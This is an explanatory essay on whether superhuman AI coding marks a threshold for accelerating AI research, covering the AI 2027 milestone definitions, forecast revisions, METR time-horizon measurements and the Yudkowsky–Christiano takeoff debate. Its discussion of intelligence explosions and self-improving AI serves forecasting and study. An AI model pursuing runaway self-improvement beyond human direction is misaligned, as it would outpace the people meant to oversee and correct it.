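# Is superhuman coding a threshold for accelerating AI progress, or one point on a gradual curve?

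## How AI research is done, and four things "threshold" can mean

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build better ones. Much of that help is with writing software, and some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once an AI can do all of a company's coding better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. They call such a system a superhuman coder. Others expect research to speed up gradually as AI gets better at coding, with no single threshold. This is part of a wider disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The disagreement matters because a sharp threshold could leave governments and AI companies little time to react.

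### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same training data if the hardest material came last. Dozens of other ideas need the same staff and chips, so someone has to decide whether to test this one. Someone then writes the code that reorders the data, and the company's computers train one small model the new way and another the old way, which may take hours or days. Next, someone has to judge whether the difference between the models is real or just noise, and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Many ideas fail at this point. If this one passes, the team repeats the test at larger scale and eventually builds the change into the company's next main training run.

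The cycle uses both labour and experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that neither is much use alone, because researchers need chips to tell good ideas from bad ones, and chips without researchers sit idle or run pointless tests.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides research labour into two kinds, based on the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers mostly carry out experiments: they write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists mostly come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas deserve compute and make sense of unexpected results. Forecasters call skill at choosing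 what to try, and at learning from the results, research taste. The two jobs are not fully distinct, since both involve interpreting results, with the workshop's scheme assigning routine analysis to engineers and surprising results to scientists.

A superhuman coder would therefore take over most of the work of carrying out research, but not necessarily any of the decisions about what to pursue. Companies currently divide the work between AI and people in a roughly similar way. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

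### Software, hardware and three measures of speed

The cycle produces software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, which yield more capability from the same computing power. The other source of AI progress is more computing power, which companies get by spending more or buying better chips. The difference matters for takeoff because new chips need factories, while a better training method can be used as soon as someone finds it.

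Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, collects several such estimates. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold. For language models, one estimate had training efficiency doubling about every eight months up to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Forethought settled on roughly six months after allowing for improvements that companies make after the main training. This figure leaves out software changes that let a model do something no earlier model could, which are much harder to quantify. Forethought suspects that these changes have mattered more than efficiency.

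Effective compute combines hardware and software in one measure. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress, so a company that doubles both has four times the effective compute.

Two further measures describe how AI help changes the pace of research. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers and engineers would have to work, without AI, to match what they get done with it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares an uplift of ten to putting every researcher in a time-warp bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This would get more done than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The software progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than it would without. It is normally much smaller than the labour uplift,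 because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

A small example shows how the three fit together. Take a company whose software efficiency doubles twice a year, Forethought's estimate, and whose training compute, to keep the numbers round, also doubles twice a year. Its effective compute doubles four times a year. AI tools now give the staff a labour uplift of 4, while experiment compute stays where it would have been anyway. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

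(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

The software progress multiplier is 4 to the power 0.55, or about 2.1, so software efficiency now doubles about 4.3 times a year instead of twice. Training compute still doubles twice a year, so effective compute doubles about 6.3 times a year instead of four. Making researchers four times as fast therefore makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

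Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, runs this kind of arithmetic in the other direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the company had been advancing about twice as fast as in the year before. Cotra reasons from this finding that if AI caused all or most of the doubling, software progress must be running two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, which makes the labour uplift the square of the software figure, or four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it shows why people can differ by a factor of five on "how much AI speeds up research" without disagreeing, because they may be quoting different measures.

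### Where the dispute comes from

The idea of a threshold dates from before any AI could write a program. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's threshold was very high because it required superiority at everything, with no special role for coding.

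Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's argument into a question about returns, asking how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its own design. Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As the team drew out a control rod in stages, the radiation rose each time and then levelled off. After a further pull of twelve inches, it kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down, though k was only 1.0006. A small, smooth increase in k had turned a reaction that levels off into one that grows without limit.

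Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium. With k well below one, self-improvement dies out. With k slightly above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. With k far above one, a single system improves itself very quickly. His own case for a fast takeoff rested largely on human history. Evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, and people then built science and industry without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could make such improvements to itself, so he argued that its growth should be steeper than ours. Unlike a pile of uranium, it would also look for ways around whatever was slowing it down.

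The best-known case for a continuous takeoff came five years later, in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that it is easier to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. To make this testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

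When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that there are always precursors but denied that they settle whether progress is gradual. He pointed out that an almost critical reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers are, and that things people deliberately optimise tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky answered that this explained why AI might go differently but gave no reason to think it would.

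Since then the argument has shifted from the world economy to what happens inside AI companies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using economic growth as the measure. In 2023 the economic modeller Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compared this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which you still would not want to ski down. Continuous progress can be fast, though people on both sides have often treated "continuous" and "slow" as the same claim.

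*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put coding at the centre of the debate with a scenario of rapid takeoff in which the superhuman coder is the first big milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, followed it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, in which AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without needing human researchers. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes the gradual view, arguing that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and in an important sense is already under way.

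### Four readings of "threshold"

People who call superhuman coding a threshold can mean at least four different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Distinguishing them also helps avoid a problem Toner and colleagues encountered at their workshop, where participants kept talking past each other and could fit any new result to the view they already held. Those who expected fast progress would treat a weakness, such as trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, as a tooling problem that would soon be solved, while sceptics would treat each newly automated task as unusually simple to specify and check.

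The most literal reading is that coding ability itself jumps, so that one generation of models can do part of an engineer's job and the next can do nearly all of it. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which broke the trend in playing strength even though only a little in it was new to AI. Testing this reading requires measuring many successive models on the same wide range of tasks. The longest-running attempt is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. If ability jumped, a single release would add as much to the time horizon as the earlier trend would have added in several years. The tasks have to include messy ones, with vague instructions and no clear test of success, because progress could be smooth on tidy exercises while jumping or stalling in real work.

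Ability could also rise smoothly while research speed surges near full automation, because the last bit of automation adds more speed than everything before it. If people must still do a tenth of the work, the speed-up is capped at tenfold, however fast the AI does the rest, and cutting their share to a hundredth raises the cap to a hundredfold. On this reading, "superhuman coder" is a name for the point where the surge happens. The same arithmetic can also count against a surge. If the slow part of the cycle is waiting for experiments or deciding which to run, removing the last human from coding changes little. Data from inside companies would help to decide, especially on how labour uplift and the software progress multiplier change as AI's share of the coding goes from most to nearly all, and on what engineers do with the time they save. They may keep finding new kinds of work that AI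 cannot yet do, a possibility that Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie.

In the third meaning, illustrated by Fermi's reactor, the threshold is the point where feedback becomes self-sustaining. Better AI does better research, and each round of improvement is enough to bring on the next at least as quickly, even with no new chips. This doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, and Forethought stresses that its own analysis of such an explosion assumes none. The evidence for it would be successive doublings of capability taking less and less time with hardware held fixed. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Forethought asks what happens once AI has automated all of AI research, while the AI Futures Project looks for the runaway feedback mainly in research taste. For superhuman coding to be the threshold in this sense, feedback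 would have to become self-sustaining at or very near the coding milestone.

Or the milestone may be only a marker, a named point on a smooth curve, much as an eighteenth birthday marks adulthood without causing it. The AI Futures Project's model partly fits this reading because it uses the same formulas before and after the coding milestone, although its builders add that new dynamics emerge there. If the marker reading is right, a company just short of the milestone should be doing research almost as fast as one just past it, and reasonable people should be able to disagree by months about when a company reached it. A visible bend in research speed at the milestone would count against this reading if outside causes, such as a large delivery of chips, could not explain it. A fast takeoff alone would not, since a smooth curve can be very steep at the milestone.

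## What the coding milestones say exactly

Whether superhuman coding could be a threshold in any of these senses depends on what an AI must do to count as a superhuman coder (SC). Two forecasts published alongside *AI 2027* define the term. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an SC would arrive, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how fast AI would progress from there. In both, a company has an SC if it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing AI research's coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding here includes setting up and running experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

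### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

The 5% is a limit on compute. An AI that matched the best engineers but needed half of the company's chips would not count, and it would leave less compute for the experiments it writes code for. The definition concerns what the company could run, so an SC might exist before anyone deploys it at scale.

The two factors of 30 multiply. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 top coders, equal to 900 top coders per researcher. (Lifland and Jurkovic count only research engineers, so they require fewer agents.) Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such a workforce would make coding about 100 times faster. The speedup would be less than 900-fold because extra workers add less than extra speed does.

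Speed means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that types very fast but spends hours on dead ends can still be slow. The words "on average" are ambiguous. Suppose ten tasks each take the best coder an hour, and an AI does nine of them 40 times faster but is no faster on the tenth. Its average speed-up is about 36, which passes. But it takes about 1.2 hours to do all ten tasks, which is only about eight times faster than the person. Averaging the speed-ups therefore lets an AI pass despite a serious weakness that would hold back everything else.

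The last clause allows an SC to choose or interpret experiments but doesn't require it. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it could already do the rest of a top researcher's job.

### The automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project adopted a weaker main milestone, the automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. A company with 500 human coders has an AC if it could remove all 500, give 5% of its compute to AI agents, and still move as fast as it would with the 500 people and no AI. This definition includes neither factor of 30. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI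 for software engineering.

The AC milestone compares AI alone with people alone. People might still add a great deal to the AI's work, so a company with an AC could have good reasons to keep every engineer.

The forecasters expect an AI that only matches the human staff to increase coding labour far more than twofold. By August 2026 they were tracking coding uplift, the labour uplift for coding alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that it would be about 20 when an AC arrives, while their full model gave 32. These figures are probably so high because an AC has to do everything the engineers do, including the tasks AI is worst at. By the time it can manage those, it should be doing the rest much faster than people.

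One reader objected that no amount of uplift shows that AI can work alone. A tool might make engineers 50 times faster and still produce nothing without them. This seems right, so uplift can only be indirect evidence for an AC. In describing its model, the AI Futures Project places the AC milestone at the point where AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks.

### The rest of the ladder

Each coding milestone is the first in a series. The next is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can replace all human researchers, followed by the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The December 2025 version added a milestone between SIAR and ASI called top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts in all areas.

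| Rung | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | SC: 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times faster than the best coder | AC: as productive alone as the whole human coding staff without AI |
| SAR | Does the best researcher's job, with the same two factors of 30 | Matches a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| SIAR | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | The same gap, without the factors of 30 |
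| TED-AI | Not used | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median professional, at every cognitive task | The same gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. The forecast behind the scenario was much less certain. Assuming the same SC date, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range for superintelligence of June 2027 to beyond 2100.

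The AI Futures Project explained the switch from SC to AC only in a footnote, which mentions the weaker efficiency requirement. The design of the newer model suggests a fuller explanation. The April 2025 forecast assigned each milestone a speedup in software progress, using one guess for an SC (fivefold), another for an SAR, and a simulation for the values between. The exact speed and number of agents at each milestone therefore mattered. The newer model calculates coding help and research taste at every level of capability, so the milestone no longer has to specify those numbers.

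The same equations apply before and after an AC arrives. The "new dynamics" come from a change in which part of the equations matters most. Before an AC, the pace of progress depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over coding. Afterwards, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of experiment compute, and the pace depends mainly on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. Once there is an SAR, a fast takeoff usually requires self-sustaining feedback.

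One of the model's inputs describes how difficult different coding tasks are for AI. Automation comes almost all at once if most tasks become possible at about the same level of capability, and more gradually if there is a long tail of hard tasks. Whether coding automation looks abrupt or gradual in the model therefore depends partly on what the forecasters assume about task difficulty.

### Why coding

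Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over running experiments before it took over choosing them, mainly because of training data. There is a lot of human-written code to learn from. Code is also easier to check than a research idea, since a computer can test a program automatically, while experts may need years to judge whether a paper advanced its field. Easy checking also makes it easier to generate artificial training data. Every pass through the research cycle involves coding, so automating coding would affect nearly every project in the company.

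Coding is the first milestone partly for a more practical reason, which Lifland gave in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The forecasters mainly wanted to know when AI would automate AI research as a whole, because progress might become very fast after that. But the most useful trend they had, METR's time horizon, measures coding, so they first predicted when AI would automate coding and then reasoned about what would follow.

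Even so, the measurements did not establish how capable an SC or AC must be, and Lifland said in the interview that people "disagree wildly" about this. In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that an SC would need a time horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

### How the dates moved

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
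|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The first three rows are medians. Because an AC is easier to reach than an SC, the forecasters' views moved further between April and December 2025 than the dates did. Jurkovic's April 2025 median was also 2028, and the two models behind these forecasts mostly gave dates of 2027 or 2028 before the authors adjusted for what the models left out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that several newspapers later exaggerated the delay by comparing the new medians with 2027, which had been the single most likely year.

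Most of the delay came from changes to the modelling, with new evidence about AI playing a smaller part. On Lifland's central settings, one of the April 2025 models gave January 2027 for an SC, while the December model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to expecting AI to speed up research less before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug made its intermediate speedups too high. If AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the SC milestone, the halfway value was meant to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Three other changes each added about a year: revised parameter estimates, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input to research.

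The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026, this time because of new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an AC from three years to one.

In August the forecasters added coding uplift as a way to predict the date, and they now trust it more than the time horizon. They assume that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, with a doubling time of five months. For uplift to reach 20, the part that AI adds must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting point. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at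 4. From that starting point, and with the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derived from such surveys, an AC would arrive in early 2027. Kokotajlo chose lower numbers partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At that pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

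On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's report of doubled progress at Anthropic and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If METR is right, AI's speedup of progress is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Since an SAR must also be able to replace the coding staff, the new forecast implies an AC by 2027 too.

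### Benchmarks and production code

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the April 2025 forecast, disagreed with its co-authors from the start, giving a median of 2033 for an SC. Schwarz (2025) explained why in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. Both groups began from an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours and about 500 lines of code. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to get from there to an AI that could do all the coding at a real company.

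They disagreed most about feedback. RE-Bench tasks come with a score, but at work an engineer often gets a vague description and no tests. FutureSearch allowed about 18 months for AI to learn to handle this, while the other authors allowed 4.5. Schwarz argued that training an AI to do a project that takes a person six months can hardly take much less than six months, because developers need about that long to produce examples or check results. FutureSearch also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of problem from making small edits, so the trend on small edits was a poor guide. It expected costs to fall more slowly than the others did, and it allowed more time for unforeseen problems, especially in getting many agents to divide up a job and combine the results. These four differences add up to 39 months.

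Lifland and Jurkovic had accepted that such gaps exist and built them into the forecast, so the dispute was over their size. Later evidence partly supports each side. Even after models could complete 14-hour tasks half the time on METR's tests, Kokotajlo put real coding uplift at only 2, the sort of gap FutureSearch had in mind. But the November forecast makes 2033 look very late. That forecast has a related weakness, though. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration with an index that combines many tests, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new forecast, notes that most of those tests have clear goals and checkable answers. FutureSearch had objected that success on such tasks is too little evidence of how models will do on messy ones.

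### What counts as coding?

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) raised a different objection, that nobody had said exactly what work the milestones cover. Newman pointed out that building a better model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and doing safety checks, and that some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get done, so the slow tasks would hold back the very large speed-ups in the forecast. Newman asked for a list of what was in and out of scope.

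Ryan Greenblatt replied that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. An SC has to beat every research engineer at every research engineering task, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Lifland said the milestones were meant to include everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research, though probably not data collection, and admitted to not putting much effort into drawing the boundary. Lifland considered the boundary less important than Newman did, because AI would probably automate different kinds of work at similar times.

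In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman (2025) withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But Newman added that if the milestones are so demanding, they may take longer to reach. Lifland had said in the discussion that AI was unlikely to automate coding long before other fuzzy work, because coding projects that take months have few intermediate results that a computer can check and often have vague goals. Newman concluded that a superhuman coder (SC) would have to be close to a general AI.

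Greenblatt's reading makes a large speed-up at the SC milestone more plausible, but partly by definition, because an AI doesn't count as an SC while any coding task still holds it back. If Newman is right about how general an SC must be, a speed-up at that point would come from broad ability, with coding as its most visible part.

### Do any companies have one yet?

Public evidence from late 2026 suggests that no company has an SC, because none has AI that meets the speed clause. An SC should make coding about 100x faster. Kokotajlo's August estimate was 2x, Anthropic's staff had reported 4x, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate for October was about 10x, though hers covers all research labour and not only coding. The division of work that the definition assumes does largely exist, as AISI reported in November.

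Outsiders cannot check the clauses on cost and numbers, because they would need to know how many agents a company could run on a twentieth of its compute and how well each would perform, and companies guard this kind of information. The public version of METR's report on Anthropic leaves out the specific evidence behind its judgement about training compute, according to 凤凰网. The requirement that an SC can handle tasks in any researcher's area of expertise is no easier to check without the list Newman asked for.

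For an AC the answer is less clear. By Kokotajlo's August figure, companies were a long way off. If coding uplift was already 10 in October, it needed only one more doubling to reach 20, which would take about five months at Kokotajlo's rate. Continued hiring doesn't show that a company lacks an AC. Lifland thought that Anthropic's research staff might be tripling, but a company with an AC could still want more engineers if people and AI together do better than AI alone. A direct test would compare what one team gets done in a few months without AI with what a similar team gets done without human coders. A company that doesn't run a test like this could pass the AC milestone without knowing when it did.

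## Does coding ability rise smoothly?

If coding ability itself jumped between model generations, METR's time horizon should show it. But the same gain in skill can look like a jump on one scale and steady progress on another.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In early 2026 it had 228, ranging from about a second of work to more than 20 hours. Each task stands alone and has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

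According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires start each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A "two-hour task" may therefore take someone who already knows the project much less than two hours.

An AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

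success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6, but would be three hours if β were 1. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how much an engineer could rely on them.

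The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are that an AI can complete, not how long it can work on its own, as people often assume. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on each one. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

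### The record so far

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The first five figures come from a January update in which METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed faulty ones. The update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, though the models themselves hadn't changed. The last figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would imply a doubling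 every 4.2 months, but those two endpoints come from different tasks.

No single release in the table equals years of earlier progress. The largest recent step is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon in under three months. At the pace METR had measured since 2023, this would have taken about five months, though it might be six because METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%. The size of this step also depends on very few tasks. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench's handful of AI research tasks, where Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

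Ryan Greenblatt had thought a jump was possible in 2025 because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Such a jump might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

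The growth rate did increase. METR's original trend, from 2019 to 2025, had horizons doubling every seven months. With the January tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending and could no longer grow so quickly. By November growth had not slowed, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is still tenfold a year. METR's public figures also show no clear sign that growth sped up again during 2026.

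Part of the earlier speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than getting from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so their horizons would have risen quickly even if their skill was growing steadily. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

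The research organisation Epoch AI also found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a test that gave models no external tools, though it had little early data for that test. A change in how companies train models seems to have sped up progress in the areas they were training for.

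### How precise are the figures?

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

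A strictly better performance can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the formula could fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which raised the estimate for long tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

These problems get worse near the top of the scale. The January collection has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It relied on estimates for the rest, and its analysis suggests that a typical estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A 50% jump between two releases would be hard to distinguish from noise, but a tenfold jump would have been visible while models were still well within the range of the tasks.

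### Why the horizon might go to infinity

Some forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards without limit, for a reason that has little to do with recent data. Suppose AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, including those that take a person decades. Then no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, so its time horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI reaches that point on some date, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially.

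A model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, can become infinite without any jump in skill. If a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 49%, its horizon is finite, because the rate crosses 50% somewhere. A slightly better model that levels off at 51% never crosses 50%, so its horizon is infinite, even though it would complete only slightly more projects.

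There is also an argument that the bend should start well before that point. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as planning or recovering from mistakes, but a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If AI is similar, later doublings in task length should be easier than earlier ones.

*AI 2027* gave this idea a lot of weight. In one version of its curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal argued in a 2025 post that the curve's shape had little justification and that it fitted METR's past measurements badly when extended backwards. The curve also guaranteed an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the doublings take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … months, which adds up to no more than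 36 months however many there are. The horizon therefore reaches infinity in three years, whether it starts at 27 hours or 27 seconds.

The following table starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. A year of work means 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder (AC) would need a one-year horizon, and Lifland's 2025 median estimate for a superhuman coder (SC) was a ten-year horizon.

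| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 29 | 53 | never |
| the same time | 22 | 34 | never |
| 10% less time | 17 | 23 | 36 |
| 20% less time | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The dates for a one-year horizon are fairly close together, but the ten-year horizon could arrive in early 2028 or in 2031. In the bottom row, the horizon goes from one year to infinity in about four months, which would look like a very sharp threshold.

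Finding out which row is right would take a long time. After 11 months, the horizon would be about 220 hours if each doubling takes as long as the one before, and about 290 hours if each takes 10% less time. METR's published intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so METR could easily mistake one for the other.

The existing data give the infinite-horizon view little support. METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Fithian's finding that difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes also counts against the idea that doublings get easier, at least over the lengths that METR can test. Neither result rules out a bend at horizons of months or years.

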